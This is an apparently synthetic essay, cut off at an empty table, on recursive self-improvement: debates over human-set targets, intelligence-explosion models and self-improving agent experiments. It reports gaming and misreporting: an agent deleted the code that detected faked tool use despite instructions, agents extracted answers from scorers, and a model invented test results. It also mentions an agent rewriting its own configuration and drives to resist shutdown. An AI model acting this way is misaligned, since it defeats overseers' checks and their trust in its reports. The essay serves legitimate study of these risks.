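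The DeepMind paper counts AlphaGo, the company's Go program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. But people set its target, which was always to win at Go, and it got an endless supply of harder opponents by playing against itself. So the paper's argument supports letting an AI invent its own practice, but not necessarily letting it decide what the practice is for. Hughes and colleagues could answer that a narrow target like Go yields only narrow ability, and they do stress that AlphaGo's kind of self-play cannot discover new science by itself. That is a good objection to narrow targets, but people can also set broad ones.

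### Wider benefits and the race with rivals

A second argument is that an AI that is good at AI research should also be good at other research, so holding it back would delay cures and other discoveries, and perhaps AI safety research too. Anthropic writes that AI able to build itself could do enormous good in science and healthcare, but also warns of a greater risk of losing control.

The weak step is the common inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions this inference, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds the same doubt into a model. The model separates the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the self-improvement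 loop to speed up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think this uneven acceleration is more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields. Gains in narrow abilities could still spill over into broad ones, since a system trying to improve its benchmark score might find a much better way of learning from few examples.

Conitzer doubts that people can hand safety research over to AI in the same way. If they fully automate the work of aligning AI with human interests, their last alignment task is to build the system that takes over that work, and he doubts they can do this well without a clear idea of what the system will face. He does think some help from capable AI is sensible. In any case, people could direct a very capable AI at medicine or safety without letting it choose its own targets.

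The third argument is that if one developer holds back, less careful rivals will take the lead. Anthropic also gave this reason for making its promise to pause conditional. At an October 2026 meeting on AI safety, Conitzer heard some participants describe the situation between developers as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Others rejected that description.

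An example shows what they might have disagreed about. Suppose two developers each value winning at 100, both sides holding back at 60, the other side winning at 20, and a disaster at 0. If both start, each has an even chance of winning.

| Chance of avoiding disaster | Start alone | Both start | Both hold back | Only the rival starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 48 | 60 | 16 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 10 |

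At 80%, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each developer does better by starting, whether its rival holds back (80 against 60) or starts (48 against 16), so both start and get 48 instead of 60. At 50%, a developer that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too, because 60 is more than 50. The problem is then trust, which inspections and agreements can help with. Restraint therefore becomes easier the more dangerous both sides believe self-improvement to be, but it fails if even one side is optimistic.

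The competitive argument is also about speed, so it supports letting the AI choose its targets only if having people choose them takes a lot of time.

### No outside test of success

People usually test a system by comparing what it does with what they wanted it to do. If they never specified what they wanted, they have nothing to compare it with, and they can't tell when the system has finished. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that any safety check will expire. They define the estimated risk of a product *A* as the harm *h* that an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at time *t*:

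*R*<sub>*t*</sub>(*A*) = E[ *h*(*A*) | what the observer knows at *t* ]

A product passes if this risk is at most some limit ε. The check fails over time if one product passes and a later one from the same system exceeds the limit. An open-ended system produces novel products by definition, so later products are harder to predict from the ones that passed. With a fixed reward, we can at least reasonably expect behavior that earns a high reward.

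This doesn't prove that later products will be worse, because unpredictable products aren't necessarily harmful. The authors acknowledge that misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. A safety test also doesn't have to measure success. An engineer can check whether an agent left its test environment or copied its weights without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. But the engineer can't list in advance every kind of harm that a truly novel system might cause.

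The lack of a stopping point is easier to deal with, because people can limit the time or computing power, but it is hard to know where to set the limit. FunSearch, a program-writing system from Google DeepMind, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins, according to Sheth and colleagues. Its users could recognize the result because FunSearch had a score. Without a score, they would have struggled to tell whether the search was useless or just slow.

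Sheth and colleagues also argue that no open-ended system can maximize speed, novelty and safety together. They don't want to stop open-ended research, but they would accept more freedom in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery, where a failure could be severe or irreversible. They illustrate this trade-off with examples rather than proving it, but it is a reasonable guide to where a human-specified target matters most.

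### Losing track of what changed

Overseeing a system requires some understanding of it. If the system changes itself faster than people can study the changes, they will approve changes they don't understand. Conitzer compares this to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, few people will challenge a superhuman AI that argues for the safety of an even more capable one. He suggests that, in the extreme case, asking people for feedback might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

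Open-ended systems make it harder to work out afterwards what happened. Engineers often look for a cause by changing one thing and running the system again. In an open-ended system, a small early change can alter everything that follows, so they learn little from the comparison. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, an AI agent, set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behavior two weeks later. A change to a network's weights would have been much harder to read than this text file.

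Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system is no longer open-ended once people can't understand its products, because those products are no longer learnable for them. They treat human understanding as a minimum requirement and suggest designing systems that explain their discoveries or even aim to teach. Sheth and colleagues propose limiting how much each product may differ from the one before. But a developer racing against competitors will be tempted to skip both measures, since explanations and small steps take time.

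People can also lose track of what an AI has changed when it is improving at a specified task. A loop that makes a hundred edits overnight can leave its owner with a training script that nobody understands. The owner can still check whether the script trains a better model, which isn't possible without a target.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that each generation of AI has some safety property, such as honesty towards its overseers, and passes it on to the next generation with probability 0.98. The chance that the property survives 20 generations is

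0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67

A process that works 98% of the time in each round has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once over 20 rounds, and more than a 50% chance over 35.

The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that generations are independent, so that a long record of success is no evidence about the next one. If some methods of building a successor are sound and others are flawed, a family of models that has kept the property for ten generations probably uses a sound one. Errors could become more likely with each generation, because more capable systems are harder to check. People might also notice when a model loses the property and restore it.

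| Assumption | Chance that generation 20 has the property |
|---|---|
| A 2% risk of loss at every step | 0.67 |
| Half of all methods never lose it, and half lose it 4% of the time | 0.72 |
| The risk starts at 2% and grows by a tenth at each step | 0.30 |
| A 2% risk at every step, but people restore a lost property half the time | 0.96 |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Repair makes by far the biggest improvement in them, even when it works only half the time. Repair depends on the loss being reversible and on somebody noticing it, which is why losing outside tests and understanding matters so much here. A model that has become deceptive may hide this from the people who would repair it.

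The risk of losing a safety property over repeated rounds of improvement depends on the number of rounds and the risk in each, so it also applies to improvement toward a set task. It is a reason to oppose open-ended improvement in particular only if having no target raises the risk in each round or makes the property harder to restore. A set target could even increase the risk if models that lose the property score higher and the loop keeps them.

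### Whether a set target is safer

Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* is the classic challenge to the proposal that AI should improve itself only towards targets that people set. A more capable AI will usually be better at whatever it is trying to do, from winning at chess to curing a disease. So an AI that can plan ahead and change itself has a reason to improve itself, even if nobody asked it to. For similar reasons, it has an incentive to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. If this is right, setting a target doesn't prevent self-improvement in directions that nobody chose, and may even give the AI a motive for it.

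The strength of that motive depends on the task. An agent with an hour to speed up a script gains nothing from a week of retraining, but one with an unlimited goal, plenty of time and access to its own weights could gain a lot. More capability isn't always the best means to a goal, either. Schmidhuber's machine deletes most of its software when one simple action earns the most reward. An AI can also have a reason to improve itself and not act on it, depending on its training. Omohundro's argument therefore supports limiting the time, resources and access that come with a target more than it supports giving up on targets.

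*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) raises a different doubt by distinguishing what the designer wants, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents come to want. Biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but people want food, sex, love, justice and much else. They use birth control, and they would lose much of what they value if they devoted themselves to having as many descendants as possible. So it can be good for agents to develop goals other than the one they were selected for, and a powerful optimizer that sticks to a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

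This gives designers little reassurance, because people departed from evolution's incentives to suit themselves, and an AI might do the same with ours. Ecoffet and colleagues are unsure how far anyone can steer an open-ended process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but releasing cane toads in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem it was meant to solve.

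Agents that emerge from an open-ended process can have goals of their own even when no one has set a target, and Omohundro's argument applies to those goals too. A set target gives people a better chance of noticing that something has gone wrong, because they can compare the AI's behavior with it, but it does not make the AI safe.

### When AI research feeds on itself

All these risks become more urgent if AI starts to speed up its own progress. I. J. Good thought that self-designing machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but in economic models, whether one happens depends on two opposing effects.

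Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Suppose that software grows at the proportional rate

*g* = *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *S*<sup>−*b*</sup>

The exponent *a* describes how much extra labour helps. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent *b* describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. With a fixed number of human researchers, *L* stays the same while *S* rises, so growth slows.

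Now let AI do the research. Better software allows the same chips to run more AI researchers, or better ones, so suppose that *L* rises in proportion to *S*. With units chosen so that *L* = *S*, the formula becomes

*g* = *S*<sup>*a*</sup> × *S*<sup>−*b*</sup> = *S*<sup>*a* − *b*</sup>

Growth speeds up as software improves only if *a* is greater than *b*. If they are equal, growth stays steady, and if *a* is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the work. For example, if *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and the first doubling of *S* takes 12 months, the next takes 8.5 months and the one after that takes 6. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so some limit outside the model would have to slow growth before then, because nothing real becomes infinite. If the values of *a* and *b* are swapped, the first three doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months.

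Researchers can estimate the ratio *a*/*b* from history. When growth is steady, the extra labour offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so *a*/*b* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers and find that software has probably grown faster, which puts the ratio above 1 and points to an explosion. But the computing power available to those researchers also grew quickly, and a comparison with headcount alone attributes its contribution to the researchers.

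### Limited computing power and other brakes

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Suppose that research effort combines labour with experimental computing power *E*:

effort = *L*<sup>*s*</sup> × *E*<sup>1 − *s*</sup>

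Here *s* is labour's share of the contribution. If *E* stays fixed and *L* rises with *S*, effort grows only as fast as *S*<sup>*s*</sup>, and the condition for acceleration changes from *a* > *b* to

*s* × *a* > *b*

If labour's share is one third, *a* has to be more than three times *b*. The example above, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, is then no longer explosive.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments whenever *S* doubles, then effective experimental power rises with *S*, and the condition goes back to *a* > *b*. They expect the need for experiments, and the months it takes to train each new model, to slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion.

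That reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help mainly in very large training runs. If so, small experiments could miss the most valuable ideas. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising *A* above 10 adds nothing.

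Another question is how well labour can replace computing power. If it is a poor replacement, a huge number of AI researchers will mostly wait for experiments to finish. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models of the data give different answers, and the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, calls the findings inconclusive. AI companies could learn more by randomly varying how much labour and computing power their research teams get, though this would be expensive.

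Other brakes are possible even with plenty of computing power:

- **Easy gains may run out.** Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can never more than double.
- **Large teams are hard to coordinate.** Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that somebody, or some software, still has to divide the work and put the results together.
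- **Some tasks may still need people.** In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cheaper AI is not enough. The share of research that only humans can do must also shrink fast enough, and the slower of the two processes determines whether progress explodes.

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on their own version of the condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that over roughly the last two years, each point raised productivity by about 9% at most. They calculate this from a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over a 16-point rise in the index, and they consider the reported speed-up very likely an exaggeration.

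The result is sensitive to its inputs. The 15% threshold is based on software efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest figure is probably higher. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

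None of these formulas includes a term for who sets the target. They cover the choice of target only indirectly, as one of the tasks that may still need people. If people are slow to choose targets, letting the AI choose would speed up the loop. That speedup makes open-ended improvement both attractive and dangerous.

### Co-improvement as a middle position

Weston and Foerster, both at Meta, propose keeping people in the research, an approach they call co-improvement. Developers would build AI to do research with people, and would measure and train its skill as a collaborator as deliberately as they now train its coding. People and AI would jointly identify problems, create benchmarks, design experiments, analyze errors, and work out safety methods and values. This should also make the people better researchers.

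They argue that this would be faster and safer than full self-improvement. It should be faster because AI cannot yet do all the research alone, and people and AI are good at different things. Past breakthroughs took people years of effort and many dead ends, so a good collaborator should help find the next ones sooner. It should be safer because people can steer at every step, while a fully autonomous system might pursue an idea of progress that leaves out human needs.

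Co-improvement falls between the two positions on targets, because the AI helps people choose what to work on. Weston and Foerster don't specify who decides when the people and the AI disagree, and that matters more as the AI becomes the better researcher. People might formally share the choice while always accepting the AI's suggestion, as with Conitzer's judge.

The claim that people and AI work faster together may also hold only for a time. Weston and Foerster, writing in 2025, expect AI to surpass people in more and more areas. Working together is faster while people contribute something that AI cannot. After that, each step that waits for a person slows the work down, and a company under pressure will want to remove it. In the model, human labour would then be a fixed input, like *E* above, and would make an explosion less likely. That could be a good reason to keep people involved,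 but the reason is safety, and the developer would have to accept being slower.

Weston and Foerster regard co-improvement as a temporary alternative to self-improvement. If it succeeds, they expect it to lead to a superintelligent system that can improve itself, but only after people have had more chances to guide it.

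## Experiments in which AI improves towards a score that people chose

AI systems can already improve a great deal while people choose the target. In experiments since 2025, they have rewritten their own scaffolds, sped up the training of the models they run on, and outperformed researchers on a problem in AI safety, each time working towards a score that people had chosen. They might improve even more without a human-chosen target, but hardly any of these experiments tested that.

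### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's machine needs with a test. Their system begins with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The language model inside it never changes, so all the improvement has to come from the scaffold. Each round works as follows:

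1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more (up to 200) if it does well.
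5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

Zhang and colleagues chose coding benchmarks because rewriting an agent is a coding task. An agent that gets better at them should also get better at rewriting itself.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real Python projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. An engineer might have made the same kinds of changes. For example, the agent became able to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to try a problem several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

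People chose the benchmarks, and the agents could not change them or the rules for picking parents, so the agents were improving at tasks that people had specified. Zhang and colleagues call the search "open-ended exploration" because the archive keeps agents that look unpromising, but they suggest that a truly open-ended version would let the tasks evolve too.

They also ran versions of the system with one part missing. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks.

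| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points even without recursion, when the original agent did all the rewriting. Letting improved agents do the rewriting added 11 more. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary trial and error, though recursion helped. The archive mattered more than recursion, because without it one bad edit makes every later edit harder. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because a SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only on Polyglot. Three of those runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

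### Newer agents, and gains that do not carry over

Better language models have since raised these scores more than self-editing did. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) began with a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Before any self-editing, its starting agent solved 68.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench sample, already well above the score of the best agent of 2025. Self-editing then raised this to 78.3%, and raised the score on a Polyglot sample from 50.8% to 93.2%.

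Their method gives the agent more evidence for each edit. In the 2025 system, an agent usually bases each edit on one failed attempt. With the new method, it can also compare its attempts at several tasks, or its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. With the same number of test runs, the earlier Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well, reached only 73.3% and 77.9%.

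Other successors have changed different parts of the design. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a score of 71.0% on SWE-bench for a system of agents that evolve as a group, though scores from different underlying models don't show which method is best. Hyperagents makes the improvement procedure itself editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

It is less clear that these agents are becoming better programmers in general. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues reran the Darwin and Huxley machines on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both machines selected agents by their scores on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. Ren and colleagues then tested the final agents on two other benchmarks.

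| System | SWE-bench Pro (used for selection) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE (no task scores) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin machine gained almost 27 points on the benchmark that people had chosen for it and nothing on the other two, which also test coding. Gains carried over better in 2025, when the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled its Polyglot score, from 14.2% to 28.9%, possibly because it started with crude tools, and fixing those helps on any coding benchmark. An agent that starts out better may have little left to gain except by exploiting quirks of the benchmark. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, some gains did carry over, as the Darwin machine improved by 6 points on SWE-benchVerified but again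 not at all on Polyglot.

The experiment in the last row of the table comes closest to testing whether the score was necessary. In Ren and colleagues' method, ELITE, the agent reads its own code, identifies seven weaknesses, and writes a separate fix for each. It then combines the fixes that seem compatible. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs, but nobody measures how well it solves tasks until the end. The final agent nearly matched the other systems on SWE-bench Pro and beat them on the other benchmarks. ELITE took about 5 hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin machine.

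In a comparison that better isolates the effect of the score, Ren and colleagues again let the agent write seven fixes, but kept whichever resulting agent scored highest on SWE-bench Pro instead of combining the fixes. The final agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, while its scores on the other two benchmarks fell to 70.0% and 62.0%. This was a single run, but it fits the idea that some of the gain from selecting on a score comes at the expense of general ability.

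ELITE still doesn't show that an AI can improve without any human target. People decided that the AI should be a coding agent and wrote the checks. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks, the final agent scored almost 11 points lower than the starting one, averaged across the three benchmarks. ELITE does suggest that people can sometimes get better results by setting a general purpose than a precise score. The method also works with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, raising an established agent's score from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and by 8 and 6 points on the other two benchmarks.

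### AlphaEvolve and Google's own infrastructure

AlphaEvolve works on a simple starting program that the user supplies, rather than on its own scaffold. The user also describes the problem and, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), typically provides the evaluator. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the better programs found so far. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. The evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the scores help determine which programs the models receive next.

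Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a new scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. By then Google had used the rule for over a year, and its engineers could read and debug the rule because it is ordinary code. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

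The result closest to self-improvement is a 23% speed-up of one routine that Google uses to train Gemini, the family of models inside AlphaEvolve. It cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the routine became 1.23 times as fast, it took about 19% less time, so it must have accounted for only about 5% of training:

0.19 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

This feedback loop is real but weak. Google would need about 69 savings of 1% to halve the training time (0.99<sup>69</sup> ≈ 0.5). The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since optimizing such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

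A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The update also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind selected these successes, and the update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is hard to say how much stronger the loop has become.

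### A faster training script

In Anthropic's speed-up test, Claude repeatedly rewrites a small training script, runs it and times it. The gains are much larger than AlphaEvolve's, partly because the script leaves far more room for improvement. Google's engineers had already optimized much of the code they gave to AlphaEvolve.

Suppose the original script took an hour. The threefold speed-up that Claude Opus 4 averaged in May 2025 would cut that to 20 minutes, and the 52-fold speed-up of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would cut it to 69 seconds. A skilled researcher would get it down to 15 minutes after four to eight hours of work.

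Claude went from slightly below that human mark to far above it in under a year. The test doesn't show how far a person would get in a month. It also suits a fixed score unusually well, because everyone agrees on what "faster" means and a computer can measure it in minutes.

### Agents doing alignment research

Research is usually harder to score, so Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a problem with a clear measure of success for their study of automated alignment research, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They asked how much of a stronger model's ability a small, weak model could bring out by teaching it. This setup stands in for a future in which people may have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

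They measured the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They came up with their own methods, ran experiments, and shared findings on a forum. Their best score was 0.97. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of an agent's work.

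That comparison somewhat favors the agents. They worked for a total of 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search, and 0.97 is probably an overestimate. The gap is still very large. People had chosen both the problem and the score.

The agents did better when people gave each of them a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, they soon converged on the same few ideas. But in preliminary trials, they did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps, because it stopped them from running a small test before committing to a large experiment. In this case, at least, people got good results by choosing the target and leaving the method to the AI.

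The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another strong one failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but they also observe that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

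A follow-up in August 2026 had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). People chose three to five benchmarks for each problem and kept another one hidden. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only the easiest ones.

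The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. The top method for each of the ten problems also improved the result on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. This is consistent with the earlier finding that broad directions helped, because they did so by keeping the agents from all trying the same thing.

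On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. But the researchers had one attempt each, and the agents could make more than 150 attempts in a single run. The best human proposal also came much closer to the agents' best result, which Anthropic describes as 20% better.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This is a substantial result on a production-scale model, but Sonnet 5 developed its methods directly on that model, so the experiment did not address the earlier problem of moving a method from small models to large ones.

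In the follow-up, another copy of Claude had to read and approve the code before an agent could train a model on the ten problems. People had written the rules that this copy enforced, but they did not approve each method.

### Whether the score measures what people want

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear example of a meaningless high score. When its input was very long, the Claude model inside the agent sometimes claimed to have run tests and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this. Their software added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was faking tool use.

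One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the model's tendency to invent test results. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, despite being instructed to leave them alone. The model could then still invent test results without the check detecting it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that such gaming was more common when the code was visible. They noticed the gaming in this case, but a system that used only the score would have ranked this agent first.

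Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tasks difficult to game, but none of them predicted what their agents would do. Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Running a program is a sensible way to check it, but it defeats the purpose of the study, which was to learn how to supervise a model when nobody can check its answers. In the follow-up, the monitor found cheating attempts in 2.4% of the agents' transcripts.

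Better security can prevent some of this. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that AIDE², a successor to these systems, retains changes to itself only after a hidden evaluation. Hidden tests make it harder to exploit a particular set of questions, but they don't help if people chose the wrong thing to measure.

Choosing the right thing to measure can take a lot of work even when nobody is cheating. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes how the experts spent many months refining what they asked for, often discovering a missing constraint only when they saw early results. A mathematician can recognize an invalid solution and correct the evaluator, but a missing measure of safety is harder to notice. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that its follow-up did not measure political bias and checked for damage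 to only a few general abilities. A method could have worsened political bias or an unchecked ability and still received a high score.

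## Experiments in which AI sets its own tasks

AI systems can get better by practising on problems they write themselves, and in some tests this works about as well as practising on human-written problems. *LongZero* (2026) traces this self-play training back to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned without any human games. The rules of Go supply the problems and determine who wins, but a language model practising mathematics or programming has to write its own problems and needs some way to check its answers.

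### Coding problems that a model writes for itself

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model in two roles. The model writes a problem as the proposer and tries to answer it as the solver. The correct answer comes from running the code in Python.

Every problem involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns the input 3 into the output 7. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write the program from a few examples and a short description. When the proposer writes a program and an input, Python computes the output, so the answer key is correct even if the model couldn't have solved the problem itself.

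The system accepts a program only if it runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice. Zhao and colleagues supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though the model could have started without it. After that, the system shows the proposer a few of its earlier problems and instructs it to write something different.

The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

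*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1

*r* = 1 − *s* otherwise

If the solver makes eight attempts at each problem, the rewards are:

| Successes out of 8 | Success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never solves, because the solver would learn little from it. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally solve. It has no term for whether a problem is useful or interesting.

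After this training, a coding model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, up from 40.2. That was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected. The coding model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code.

Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. On the training problem types, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones were still improving. Human-curated problems sometimes worked better than self-set ones. On Llama 3.1, a model from another family, a method that used human-curated problems added 4.5 points, while self-set problems added 3.2.

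The model's growing skill at choosing what to practise seems to have contributed little to these gains. In a test on a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for new problems, the average still reached 45.4. So 5.6 of the 7 points came without any training in how to set problems.

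Zhao and colleagues also found worrying reasoning in the Llama model's output. In one passage, the stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. The example was text rather than a harmful action, and they left its cause to later research, so it is unclear whether self-play produced it.

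### Practice without an answer key

Python can't check the answers to most questions, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a vote instead. It started with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct, and a question goes into the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.

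If *p* is the share of answers that agree, the Challenger's reward is

*r* = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The Challenger earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven do and 0 if all ten do. It therefore looks for questions about which the Solver is as unsure as possible.

The obvious weakness is that a majority can be wrong. If six answers out of ten contain the same mistake, the Solver then earns reward for repeating it. To find out how often this happened, Huang and colleagues compared the majority answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-4o. The share that matched fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a separate check they used Google's Gemini as the judge and continued for a fourth round. For a model with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 42.6 on mathematics benchmarks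 before training, the results were:

| Round | Correct labels (GPT-4o) | Correct labels (Gemini) | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
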